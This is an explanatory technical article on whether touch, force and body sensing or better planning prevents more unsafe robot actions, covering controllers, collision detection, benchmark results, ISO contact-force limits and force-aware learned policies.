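# Touch, force and body sensing as a path to safer robots, and its limits

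## What robots sense and what counts as an unsafe action

Robot manipulation is the moving of objects by touch, as when a robot picks up a cup, opens a drawer or pushes a plug into a socket. For a long time, engineers programmed these motions by hand. Today the motions often come from a learned policy, a program that has learned, usually from recorded demonstrations, to turn a robot's observations into its next movements. The largest policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements.

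Most of these policies work mainly by sight. *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (Xie and Correll, 2025) found that the large general-purpose robot models of the time had been trained on images, language and the positions of joints and hands, but not on force. Some policies have since begun to use touch sensors. A robot that crushes a cup or strikes someone's arm might need better feedback from its own body, so that it detects the contact and yields, or better planning, so that it never starts the dangerous movement. Which of the two prevents more unsafe actions depends on how the robot is built, what its sensors can detect and what counts as unsafe.

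### Planner, policy and motor controller

A robot usually turns an instruction into motion through three layers, which differ most in speed. At the top, a planner chooses the sequence of steps toward a goal, such as opening the dishwasher, taking out the bowls and carrying them to the counter. The planner is often a language model, and each step lasts seconds or longer. In the middle, a policy turns the current step into movements. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026) puts the usual rate of policies at 5 to 50 position targets a second. At the bottom, a motor controller compares each joint's position with its target and corrects the difference up to 1,000 times a second.

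One pass through a large VLA's network takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, so the model cannot process new observations as often as it has to issue targets. It therefore outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that typically covers half a second to two seconds. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the model processes another observation. If a cup tips or a hand reaches in during that time, only the motor controller can respond.

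Brouwer, Citron and colleagues (2025), in *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing*, trained a robot at Stanford to pull objects out of a packed cabinet. Its policy executed actions in chunks of eight steps, at ten steps a second, so its reaction time was 0.8 seconds. The arm in *Compliance for Free* (2026) took a new observation every three steps, or about ten times a second, while a lower-level controller ran 1,000 times a second.

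How the controller responds in the meantime matters a great deal. Most policies output positions, and a standard joint controller converts the position error into motor torque:

τ = K₁ (target angle − actual angle) + K₂ (target speed − actual speed)

Here τ is the torque and K₁ and K₂ are fixed gains. If a shelf blocks the arm while the target keeps moving, the error and torque grow until the shelf gives way or the motor reaches a limit. As Zhang and Deng point out, such a controller cannot distinguish an intended contact from an obstacle. Softer controllers, such as impedance control, make the arm behave like a spring and damper so that it yields when pushed, but someone still has to choose the stiffness.

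In real robots, these distinctions are less clear. The humanoid in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* has a slow layer for language and goals, and a policy that outputs joint targets 200 times a second from cameras, fingertip touch and proprioception (the robot's measurement of its own joints). Its lowest layer, which handles balance and contact at 1,000 cycles a second, is also a trained network. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes that a fast loop fed by a slow sensor still reacts slowly, so a layer's nominal rate is not the same as its reaction time.

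### What each sensor reports and misses

A colour camera records appearance, and a depth camera adds the distance to each visible surface. Of the sensors described here, only cameras can detect an obstacle before the robot touches it. They are weakest once contact begins, because the gripper often hides the point of contact and software can only infer force from the motion the camera records. People have similar trouble without touch. Zhang and Deng cite experiments in which subjects with anaesthetised fingertips squeezed some objects too hard and dropped others, even though they could see their hands.

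Joint encoders measure the angle of each joint, and the robot uses those angles to compute where its hand is. Encoders don't directly measure anything outside the robot, but if a joint lags behind its target, something may be pushing against it.

Torque readings make that hint much stronger. Some arms carry strain gauges in every joint; others estimate torque from motor current. Either way the reading mixes the arm's own weight and motion with any outside push, so software has to separate them with a model of the arm:

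τ_contact = (torque for inertia, motion and gravity) − τ_motor

A push anywhere along the arm shows up in τ_contact. *Learning Physical Interaction* (Shan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the method's main advantages. But errors in the model also show up in τ_contact and look like contact, so engineers have to trade sensitivity against false alarms, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes. In the Stanford cabinet, the smallest force that Brouwer and colleagues could reliably tell from noise this way was about 3.3 newtons (N), the weight of a third of a kilogram.

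Finding where the push landed is harder still. A push on one link loads only the joints between that link and the base, so a contact near the base gives few useful readings. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) gives the example of a flat two-joint arm. A contact on this arm has three unknowns (two components of force and a position along the link), but the joints supply only two readings. A trained model can recover some of the missing information. In *UniTac* (2025), Fu, Li and colleagues used one to locate touches on a Franka research arm to within 8 centimetres from its joint sensors alone.

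A wrist force/torque sensor sits between the arm and hand and measures the three forces and three torques there, together called the wrench. It needs no model of the arm's dynamics, only a correction for the weight of the hand and whatever it holds. But it gives one total for everything beyond the wrist. When two fingers squeeze an object from opposite sides, their forces largely cancel in that total, so the sensor may barely register a crushing grip. It also can't detect the robot's elbow hitting a person, because that load doesn't pass through the wrist.

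Tactile sensors measure contact spread over a surface, most often a fingertip. In Zhang and Deng's comparison no type does everything:

- Pads with a small camera behind a soft gel resolve tens of micrometres, but run at only 30 to 60 frames a second.
- Piezoelectric films catch vibrations in the kilohertz range, such as the onset of slip, and are blind to steady pressure.
- The cheapest arrays measure only force straight into the surface, so they miss sideways drag.

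The soft outer layer also wears out long before the electronics. But tactile sensors can detect smaller forces than joint torques can. The Stanford arrays could distinguish about 0.5 N from noise, compared with 3.3 N for the joint torques on the same robot.

Robot skins extend touch sensing to the arm, though few robots have them. The arm in *TACTIC* (2026) had 22 square pads, each about 5 centimetres across, on its wrist, forearm and upper arm. The pads gave filtered readings 100 times a second, but again they measured only force straight into the surface, and they could not detect contact that fell between them.

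Research robots rarely carry every type of touch and force sensor. Shan and colleagues tabulated 53 recent force- and touch-aware learning methods, of which 27 used tactile sensors, 18 used a wrist sensor and 9 used joint-torque sensing. Only four combined a tactile sensor with a wrist sensor or joint-torque sensing.

### Three kinds of unsafe action

In the first kind of unsafe action, the robot is supposed to touch something but presses too hard. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes safety here as limits on the force's size, rate of change and impulse (force multiplied by duration). The right limits depend on what the robot is touching. Brouwer and colleagues found theirs by steering the robot into a plastic cup and a cardboard tea box until the cup cracked and the cardboard buckled or tore. They then capped the impulse at 20.8 newton-seconds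 for the net force and 4.8 for any single point on the tactile arrays, equivalent to a steady 26 N and 6 N over the policy's 0.8-second reaction time. They needed both caps because the joint torques give only a total when several objects press at once, and the tactile arrays cover only part of the robot.

An unintended collision is a different failure, in which the robot touches something it should have left alone. In *SafeCasa*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) inspected 100 simulated runs of a pretrained policy moving kitchen objects and found collisions and drops were the most frequent hazards. Drops are closer to excessive force than to collision, because the robot was supposed to hold the object but gripped it badly or let go too early.

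In the remaining kind of unsafe action, the robot carries out a step exactly as specified, gently and without hitting anything, but the result endangers someone. For example, it might set a pan of hot oil at the edge of a table where a child is sitting. Dangerous plans written by language models also belong in this category. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, is based on the observation that many hazards come from such physical relations between things. Counting collisions misses these hazards, and it is also an imprecise measure of safety in work that requires contact.

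### The measures

Task success is the share of runs that reach the goal, such as putting a bowl in a drawer. A force violation occurs when measured contact force exceeds the limit set for the task. The collision rate is the share of runs with an unintended contact. Some studies report its complement, as *VLSA* (2025) does with the percentage of strictly collision-free runs. Safe success means that the robot completes the task without unintended contact. Some benchmarks also rule out drops or spills.

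A robot can succeed at a task unsafely or fail at it safely. Under Kim and colleagues' scheme, an object that slips from the gripper and happens to land in the target area is an unsafe success. A robot that never moves is a safe failure with a perfect collision record, so a safety figure is of little use on its own.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between success and safety for 24 policies in simulation, using rules on things such as contact force, displaced objects and tilted cups. On LIBERO, a standard set of tabletop tasks, fifteen policies had success rates above 90% but broke at least one rule in 18 to 28% of their runs. On a set of kitchen tasks, the most successful policy finished 81.9% of its runs, but 44.2% of all its runs were both successful and safe.

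With a limit of 200 N, a yes-or-no count treats contacts of 201 N and 500 N the same, so Fan and colleagues add a severity score. For contact force, the score is the excess over 200 N divided by 200 N, capped at 1. A 201 N contact scores 0.005, and a 500 N contact scores 1.

### Why task success is a poor measure of safety

*SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) introduces a tool that checks a simulated robot against written rules at every control step. The tool computes a running score for each rule, which is positive while the robot follows the rule and negative when it breaks it. If a rule limits a contact force f to 140 N, for example, the score is 140 − f.

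One test applied that 140 N ceiling to a LIBERO task in which the robot turns on a stove and puts a moka pot on it. Of two VLAs given 50 attempts each, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 49 times and π0.5 succeeded every time. Judged by success rate alone, the task looks solved, but 42 of OpenVLA-OFT's successes and 47 of π0.5's exceeded the ceiling, always while a finger was pressing the stove button.

Most violations were brief rises in force, but others were sustained presses, and the simple ceiling doesn't distinguish between them. Mensah and Kress-Gazit therefore wrote a second rule. The force must stay below 280 N, and any force above 140 N must drop back below that level within half a second.

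| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in 50 runs | 49 | 50 |
| Successes that exceeded 140 N | 42 | 47 |
| Successes that broke the second rule | 15 | 12 |
| of these, with a sustained press | 14 | 9 |
| of these, with only a brief spike above 280 N | 1 | 3 |

Two of OpenVLA-OFT's sustained presses also spiked above 280 N.

The figure of 42 out of 49 is somewhat less alarming than it looks. A robot has to press a button to turn on the stove, and the 140 N limit follows ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share space with people, so exceeding it on an appliance does not mean that anything would have broken. The forces are also simulated, and Fan and colleagues caution that the physics engine used in their tests distorts brief impacts. Their small pilot on a real arm, scored from video, still found 4 unsafe runs among 26 successes. Even so, the success rate did not account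 for force, so a run with a light press and a run above 280 N each counted as one success.

The success flag is unreliable even as a record of success. In another task, the robot had to put two mugs on two plates, and Mensah and Kress-Gazit let OpenVLA-OFT keep running for one second after each of 47 successes. The goal held for that whole second in only 16 of them. In one run, the mug had touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted it off.

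The length of a violation determines which layer of the robot's control could have helped. Fan and colleagues found that force violations on LIBERO were typically one-step spikes, whereas a displaced object or a tilted cup tended to stay that way for dozens of steps. These simulations ran at 20 steps a second, so a one-step spike lasts about 50 milliseconds. A policy that gets new observations only every half second cannot react to such a spike, whatever sensors it has. Either the motor controller has to absorb the impact or the robot has to make contact more gently. If a press lasts longer than half a second, a policy with a force reading could in principle ease off.

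### What "more than planning" can mean

Whether body feedback prevents more unsafe actions than better planning depends on the hazard. Once a finger is on the button, a planner cannot control a 50-millisecond spike in force, while a fingertip sensor cannot detect that a gently placed pan is within a child's reach. Planning and sensing can both help with collisions, because a planner can choose a clearer route, cameras can help stop the arm before it touches anything, and force feedback can limit the damage after contact. A total across all three kinds of hazard would mostly reflect how many of each the tester included.

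Study design is a further obstacle, since most studies vary either sensing or planning, but not both. Brouwer and colleagues, for example, trained four versions of one policy on the same 100 demonstrations and hid the wrench readings, the tactile readings or both from three of them. This isolates the value of sensing, but none of the four had a better planner. Studies of planning tend to change the planner and leave the robot's senses as they were.

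A direct comparison would test one robot on the same set of hazards with contact feedback, with the improved planner, with both, and with neither. It would count force violations, collisions, dangerous steps and safely completed tasks separately, and it would hold computing power and delay fixed so that faster hardware didn't affect the results. Without such a test, the comparison has to proceed hazard by hazard, using experiments that each changed one part of the robot.

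## How a fast controller limits contact force

The motor controller can limit contact force by making the arm yield when something pushes back. It can also stop the arm when the joint readings no longer match the expected motion. Neither method needs a camera or, on many arms, a dedicated touch sensor.

### An arm that behaves like a spring

Impedance control makes the arm push according to this law:

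F = K (x_target − x) + D (v_target − v)

Here x and v are the hand's position and velocity, K is the stiffness and D is the damping. The law has the same form as the joint controller described earlier, but it applies to the hand, and engineers choose K low enough for the arm to give way. Once the hand rests against a fixed surface, the velocity terms are zero and the force equals the stiffness times the target's distance beyond the surface. If the target is 3 centimetres behind a wall, a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre gives a force of 30 N, and a stiffness of 400 gives 12 N. The controller gets x and v from the joint encoders, so in principle an arm with torque-controlled motors can yield using proprioception alone.

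Lowering the stiffness reduces the force but doesn't cap it. If a policy keeps moving the target forward, a soft arm eventually pushes as hard as a stiff one. The virtual spring also stores energy. At 500 newtons per metre and a target 10 centimetres away, the arm pushes with 50 N and stores 2.5 joules, which turn into motion if the obstacle slips aside. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) describe controllers that lower the stiffness to keep this energy under a limit, and others that give the controller a fixed energy budget. They warn that a budget that is too large has no practical effect, and that a robot within its budget can still release the energy dangerously fast. Some controllers therefore also limit power.

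Softness also reduces precision. Yuan, Held and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Force-Modulated Dexterity*, where people used a tracked glove to steer a robot arm and a many-jointed hand. One controller followed the operator's commands stiffly, another used the measured forces to soften the motion equally in all directions, and a third softened it only in directions the researchers had picked for the task. The stiff controller succeeded in picking a playing card off a table 90.9% of the time and exceeded the force threshold in 13.0% of recorded frames. Uniform softness cut those frames to 7.4%, but success fell to 37.5%. Selective softness cut them to 5.9%, with a success rate of 93.8%.

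The two soft controllers had the same sensors, so the difference in their results comes from the rule that turned force readings into motion. Uniform softness, however, was gentler than selective softness when the robot turned a nut on a bolt. Force was excessive in 8.0% of frames under uniform softness, 23.3% under selective softness and 27.4% under stiff control. The robot also turned the nut the least under uniform softness, 17.0 times per run compared with 23.7 under stiff control.

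### Detecting a collision from the joints alone

The simplest collision detector checks whether τ_contact, the difference between modelled and measured torque, exceeds a threshold. The robot in *Servo Collision Detection Control System Based on Robot Dynamics* shuts down when it does. But the modelled torque depends on acceleration, and computing acceleration from encoder readings amplifies their noise.

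The usual remedy is a momentum observer, which needs only joint positions, speeds and motor torques:

p = M q̇

r(t) = K₀ [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫ (τ_motor + Cᵀq̇ − g + r) dt ]

Here q̇ is the list of joint speeds, M the arm's inertia matrix and p its momentum. The integral runs from the start of the motion to time t. C accounts for the forces that moving joints exert on one another, g is the torque due to gravity, and K₀ is a gain that the engineer chooses. A fuller model also subtracts friction. The integral adds up the momentum that the motors and gravity should have given the arm, with r fed back as a correction. Differentiating the formula shows what the residual r measures:

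dr/dt = K₀ (τ_contact − r)

So r follows the torque from outside contact with a lag of about 1/K₀ seconds. *A Virtual Sensor for Collision Detection and Distinction with Conventional Industrial Robots* describes the observer as a low-pass filter. The controller signals a collision when the size of r exceeds a threshold, as in *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor*.

With a gain K₀ of 50 per second, the lag is 20 milliseconds. A sudden contact torque of twice the threshold sets off the alarm after 14 milliseconds, while one only 10% above the threshold takes 48 milliseconds. A torque that stays below the threshold never sets it off. A higher gain shortens the delay but lets more noise through. According to *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025), very high gains lead to false alarms, and low gains lead to missed contacts.

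Published detection delays vary by a factor of more than ten:

- 9 to 58 milliseconds in *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (2023), where a robot with several legs joined to one platform struck or clamped a traffic cone.
- About 80 milliseconds for a collision on the second link of an arm in *Disturbance Recognition and Collision Detection of Manipulator Based on Momentum Observer*.
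- 105 milliseconds in *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015), where a wheeled robot ran into a 13.6-kilogram dummy at 0.22 metres per second. At that speed, it covers about 2 centimetres before it detects anything.

The robots, obstacles and thresholds all differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods. They do show that detection takes far longer than one cycle of a 1,000-hertz controller, but much less time than a typical action chunk.

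The thresholds matter as much as the delays. The researchers set the parallel robot's force threshold by experiment at 12 N in each direction, because the estimated force deviated from the measured force. A steady press of 10 N would not have stopped that robot, although it is well above the 6 N that Brouwer and colleagues allowed at any single point on their tactile arrays.

It is easy to shorten a collision detector's delay by accepting more false alarms, so both should be measured. *Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Collision Identification of Collaborative Robots* evaluates a trained detector by the share of collisions it catches, the share of its alarms that are genuine, and its delay.

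A robot can stop needlessly even when its alarm is correct. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) compared an adaptive threshold with two less flexible settings on a simulated KUKA arm. At 600 millimetres per second, the arm stopped 3 times per task with the adaptive threshold, compared with 4 and 4.5 times with the other settings, and finished in 8 seconds instead of 10 or 11. At lower speeds, it stopped more often with the adaptive threshold than with one of the other settings, which had underestimated some contacts. A single fixed threshold can therefore be too strict for some motions and too lax for others.

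### What a delay costs in newtons

Suppose an arm presses at 10 millimetres per second on an object with a stiffness of 5 newtons per millimetre, and the force must stay below 15 N. The force rises by 5 × 10 = 50 N every second. If the robot goes 330 milliseconds without a new observation, the force rises by 16.5 N and passes the limit. If the gap is 1 millisecond, the force rises by 0.05 N. The stiffness, the force limit and the 330-millisecond interval come from a battery-case robot discussed later, in the section on learned policies.

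That comparison somewhat overstates the fast loop's advantage, because a controller that runs every millisecond does not react to every 0.05 N increase in force. With the parallel robot's 12 N threshold and an observer lag of 20 milliseconds, the alarm would come at about 13 N, which is only slightly below the limit.

The calculation also assumes a rigid arm. If the controller makes the arm yield like a spring of 0.5 newtons per millimetre, most of the commanded motion compresses this virtual spring instead of the object. The virtual spring and the object in series have a stiffness of 0.45 newtons per millimetre, so the force rises by only 1.5 newtons over the same 330 milliseconds. In this case, a stiffness chosen in advance limits the force more than the detector does, and it needs no force reading.

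None of these figures includes braking distance. An arm that decelerates at 5 metres per second squared travels another 0.01 millimetres from a speed of 10 millimetres per second, which adds 0.05 N on the rigid arm. From 250 millimetres per second it travels another 6 millimetres, which adds about 31 N. The delay matters most in slow pressing, but braking distance grows with the square of the speed. *Reacting to Contact* (2022) accounts for braking by scoring a robot's collision reflex by the total impulse. In its model, the finger stops on impact, but the heavier mass behind it keeps moving until the motors slow it down.

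### Adding force control to a vision-language-action model

*CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar controller underneath existing VLAs. The VLA still sets where the hand should go, about three times a second. A separate vision-language model, such as GPT-4o-mini, receives two camera images, the instruction and the measured force. About once a second, it classifies the robot as moving freely, approaching, in contact or retreating, and sets the stiffness and damping for each direction. Its prompt specifies the highest stiffness in free motion and the lowest in contact.

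A loop running 1,000 times a second then carries out the motion. When the measured force exceeds a safe level, the loop multiplies the language model's stiffness setting by a factor that can fall as low as 0.2, so it can soften the arm even if that setting was wrongly high.

The simulated tests used eight tasks, including inserting a peg, opening drawers and putting a mug in a microwave, and three VLAs in total. A run ended in failure if the force exceeded 30 N three times in a row. The average success rate rose from 9.86% with the original controllers to 17.29% with the adaptor, with improvements on seven of the eight tasks. The highest success rate on any task was 54% without the adaptor and 76% with it.

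The relative gain is large, but more than four in five runs still failed. Zhang and colleagues describe fewer force violations and say the remaining failures came mainly from slips and small misalignments. Both kinds of failure lower the success rate, so the rise of 7.4 percentage points does not measure how many violations the adaptor prevented.

A real Franka arm using the adaptor pushed a 3-kilogram box to a target and wiped a whiteboard. The adaptor kept the stiffness between 800 and 1,000 for the box and between 400 and 600 for the whiteboard, presumably in newtons per metre. The recorded forces stayed within the safe range, without abrupt spikes. There are no comparable force figures for the same policy without the adaptor, so these tasks show that the method can run on hardware, but not how much it helps.

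It is also unclear which part of the adaptor produced the gain, because it replaces the position controller with an impedance controller, adds force feedback and adds a language model that reasons about the scene, all at once. A fixed, moderately soft arm with no force reading might have achieved some of the gain. Testing that would take at least two more versions, one with a fixed stiffness and one with force feedback but no language model. The language model also complicates the comparison because choosing a stiffness from the look of the scene is closer to planning than to sensing. Zhang and colleagues use the 1,000-hertz loop to handle abnormal contact because the language model is too slow.

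### Force limits for contact with people

A limit of 30 N is a researcher's choice. For contact with people, the usual reference is ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It describes four ways for robots and people to share a workspace. One of them, power and force limiting, permits accidental contact as long as force and pressure stay below limits for each part of the body.

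The limits mark the onset of pain, which comes well before injury. Zanella and colleagues explain that they come largely from a University of Mainz project that pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. Those tests used slow, sustained pressure, and the specification allows at least twice the force for contacts shorter than half a second. This explains the rule Mensah and Kress-Gazit wrote for the stove button, since 140 N is the sustained limit for hands and fingers and 280 N is double that.

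The specification's limits are not fully settled. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that volunteers began to feel pain below the limits but reached the most they could bear above them. Very few of those who reached their maximum had even minor bruises. A robot that stays within the limits may therefore cause some people pain, but it probably won't injure them.

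Safety also depends on pressure, which is the force divided by the area of contact. A force of 50 N may be harmless from a padded forearm but dangerous from the tip of a screwdriver. A wrist sensor measures force but not contact area, so even a robot that measures force perfectly needs separate information about what it is holding.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. At the moment of greatest compression, both masses move at the same speed, and the spring holds the kinetic energy that they have lost:

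½ μ v² = F² / 2k, where 1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body

Setting F to the limit gives the highest permissible speed at impact:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for each part of the body. The last two columns below show the model's results for a robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms. The time to peak force is a quarter of the spring's oscillation period, (π/2)√(μ/k).

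| Body part | Force limit | Spring constant | Effective mass | Highest speed | Time to peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.14 m/s | 10 ms |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 0.68 m/s | 4 ms |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 0.62 m/s | 10 ms |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.31 m/s | 28 ms |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.39 m/s | 44 ms |

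These speeds use the sustained limits. Where the specification allows double the force for a brief contact, the speed doubles too.

As the last column shows, the force peaks about 4 milliseconds after the robot hits a hand. The shortest detection delay reported above was 9 milliseconds, so the first peak has passed before the controller detects the collision. A lower speed, a lighter arm or padding can reduce that peak, but only if it is in place before contact. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) compares a soft cover to an airbag, because the cover spreads the same impulse over a longer time.

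Detection helps after first contact, when the robot keeps pushing or traps the person against something. Trapping is also more dangerous from the start, because the body part can't recoil. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating a trapped body part as infinitely heavy, which the specification does not explicitly do. For the hand in the table, this lowers the permissible speed from 0.68 to 0.16 metres per second.

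Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose using impedance control to make the arm respond as if it were lighter, so that the formula permits a higher speed. But if the force on a hand peaks after 4 milliseconds, a 1,000-hertz controller has about four cycles to produce that effect. In that time, the arm's physical mass may affect the peak force more than the mass the controller imitates.

The specification is ambiguous about robots that react quickly. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022) discusses a robot that briefly traps someone, detects the contact and retracts. The contact is short enough to count as transient, so the higher force limit applies. But it also fits the specification's definition of quasi-static contact, because the person could not move away, and that calls for the lower limit. A fast controller might therefore double the permitted force or leave it unchanged, depending on which definition is used.

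### Industrial arms, home robots and robots that balance

A new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, appeared in February 2025. Its second part includes the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066, which Zanella and colleagues say are unchanged. The new edition uses "collaborative" only for applications, no longer for robots. The same arm may be acceptable with a foam gripper and unacceptable with a blade. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the EU listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, so a machine that follows them is now presumed to meet the safety requirements they cover.

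ISO (2025) excludes consumer products, healthcare, and service robots to which the public has access, so it does not cover many of the robots that learned policies are meant for. A kitchen robot like those in the simulated benchmarks would come under ISO 13482, the standard for service robots. ISO lists the revision of that standard, which considers physical contact between robots and people, as a final draft awaiting approval.

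Cutting the power usually makes a fixed arm safe, but it may make a two-legged robot fall over. The parallel robot described above, for example, set its commanded motor torques to zero after detecting a collision. A humanoid that did the same could fall on a person next to it. According to the proposal for a new standard published by MTA, a British manufacturing trade association, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots.

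ISO lists that new standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft under consultation, several stages from publication. It will cover legged and wheeled balancing robots only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A second part will cover how companies install and use these robots.

China has moved sooner on humanoids. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), its first six national standards for them take effect on 1 April 2027. They require a robot to update its body readings at least 200 times a second, and recommend a joint control cycle of no more than 1 millisecond and a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. The timing figures are minimum requirements for moving well and don't limit contact force. Even at 0.5 metres per second, a walking humanoid could exceed the ISO limit for a person's chest, because it may have far more than 10 kilograms behind a collision.

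### When a sensor counts as a safety function

A safety function is a part of the control system that people's safety depends on, such as a protective stop. Standards grade these functions by how rarely they fail dangerously, commonly on a scale from performance level (PL) a to e. PL d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required PL d for all safety-related control functions. The new edition sets a default for each function, and designers can depart from it if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions lists the default as PL c for an emergency stop and PL d for a protective stop. Reduced speed (at most 250 millimetres per second) also needs PL d. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard are a separate class and usually need only PL b. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the new edition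 specifies a test for the maximum force of robots in that class.

If a force reading triggers a protective stop, the grade therefore applies to the whole chain: the sensor, its wiring, the program that compares the reading with the limit, and the brakes. The designer has to show what happens when a cable breaks or the sensor sticks at zero, and how long the robot takes to stop. A very precise wrist sensor connected only to the policy's computer does not meet that standard, but a cruder joint sensor might if it has a fixed limit and a second channel to check it.

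A learned policy's use of force lacks nearly everything on that list. It has no stated force threshold for letting go, because its response to a force reading also depends on the camera images, the instruction and whatever it learned from its demonstrations. Its rate of dangerous failure is unknown, and a few hundred successful trials can't establish a rate of one in a million hours. Retraining can change its response unintentionally. The policy may also be in the middle of an action chunk when the force rises.

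Such a policy can still be useful, because a robot that presses gently will trip its protective stop less often. But the stop has to work when the policy is wrong, so engineers need to put it in a separate layer that the policy cannot override. Distance-based safety filters act before contact and can reduce how often that layer intervenes. The speed limit also has to come from outside the policy, because no force reading arrives in time to soften the first few milliseconds of an impact.

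## What force and touch change in learned policies

A policy can respond to sustained pressure by backing away, steering around the obstacle or loosening its grip, but it can't soften the first few milliseconds of an impact. Whether it responds depends on its sensors and on what it learned from its demonstrations.

### From a sensor reading to a movement

A person usually produces demonstrations by steering the robot through a task dozens of times while a computer records the sensor readings and the movements that follow them. Training then adjusts a neural network until it outputs similar movements when given similar readings. Within the network, an encoder turns each kind of reading into a list of numbers called features, and the policy computes its next action chunk from all the features together.

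A wrench is only six numbers, so it can enter the network almost unchanged. A touch array produces far more, and research groups encode it in different ways:

- Brouwer and colleagues turned the readings of their touch arrays into a tiny colour picture, 20 pixels by 5. Each pixel stands for one point on the sensor. Its red value gives the force into the surface, and its blue and green values give the two sideways forces. An image-recognition network then processes the picture like a photograph.
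- Murooka, Hoshi and colleagues (2025), in *TACT*, covered a humanoid's chest and arms with 163 sensor cells that measure touch and proximity. The policy receives the resulting 326 numbers as a single token, one of the units that a Transformer network relates to one another.
- Zhao, Kuppuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *PolyTouch*, built a robot finger with a small camera behind a soft surface and a microphone that picks up vibrations. One pretrained network encodes the images, and another encodes the sound as a chart of its frequencies over time.

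The Stanford and PolyTouch policies are both diffusion policies, which learn by removing noise. During training, the computer adds random noise to a demonstrated action chunk, and the network has to estimate that noise:

loss = ‖ ε − ε̂(Aₖ, k, o) ‖²

Here ε is the noise, Aₖ is the chunk with level-k noise mixed in, o stands for the encoded sensor readings, and ε̂ is the network's estimate of ε. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in several steps until a usable chunk remains.

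Force appears in this formula only as part of o. Nothing in the loss penalises pressing hard, so a force reading makes the policy gentler only if the demonstrator's movements depended on force. Adjusting to force is difficult for someone who steers a robot from a distance and feels nothing. *DexUMI* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by having people do the tasks themselves while wearing a hand exoskeleton. The wearers felt the objects directly, and the exoskeleton's fingertips recorded the contact with the same type of sensor as the robot hand.

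### Reaching into a packed shelf

The cabinet study by Brouwer and colleagues measured harm as well as success. The robot had two minutes to reach into a shelf of 38 by 53 centimetres, find the one red object at the back (a tea box or a can), grip it with a suction cup and bring it out. The 25 to 28 other objects covered roughly half the shelf, so the robot almost never had a path without contact. Objects could jam against the walls, and the robot's only camera, on its hand, often didn't show where the arm was pressing.

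The demonstrator steered the arm through 100 such scenes. A screen showed the camera image, the touch readings and a warning display that turned red above 80% of either force limit. If the arm exceeded an impulse limit, the recording stopped and the demonstrator had to repeat the scene. The policies therefore learned from 100 runs that all stayed within the limits.

One of the four policies received both wrench and touch readings, two received only one kind, and one received neither. Brouwer and colleagues replaced the withheld readings with zeros in training and testing, and left everything else the same. All four policies kept the camera, the arm's position and a signal for whether the suction cup had caught something. Each policy attempted the same 40 new scenes, and a run failed if it took too long or exceeded an impulse limit.

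All three policies with a force input did significantly better than the one without, largely because they had far fewer excessive-force failures. The policy with both inputs did best, with a success rate 80% higher in relative terms than the policy with neither. Adding the second force input mainly helped the robot finish on time. When one or both inputs were missing, the robot often pulled away from objects that weren't pressing on it, lost track of the target after clearing a way to it, or came back without the target.

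Brouwer and colleagues measured how the robot responded to force by counting failed reactions, moments when the force was above its limit and the hand then moved less than half a centimetre in the next 0.8 seconds. They counted 412 for the policy without force readings and 22 for the policy with both kinds. The robot recorded its readings ten times a second, so a single jam could add several counts. A policy that gets stuck also spends more time at high force, which gives it more chances to fail.

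Without force readings, a policy may learn false associations as well as fail to notice a jam. For example, a demonstrator might move right whenever something presses on the left of the hand, often while a yellow box is visible. A policy that cannot sense the force may learn to move right when it sees the box. Brouwer and colleagues suspect that this problem, known as causal confusion, explains the extra timeouts, though they did not test it separately.

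If they are right, the experiment somewhat overstates how much the sensors help. The demonstrator reacted to forces shown on a screen, and the camera-only policy had to imitate those reactions without access to the forces. It might have done better with demonstrations by someone who had only the camera, or with an additional camera that had a wider view. The study also doesn't show how much a simpler remedy would achieve. Brouwer and colleagues suggest a future comparison with a force-controlled arm whose learned motion planner uses only vision and joint readings. This would come close to testing force feedback in the controller against force feedback in the policy.

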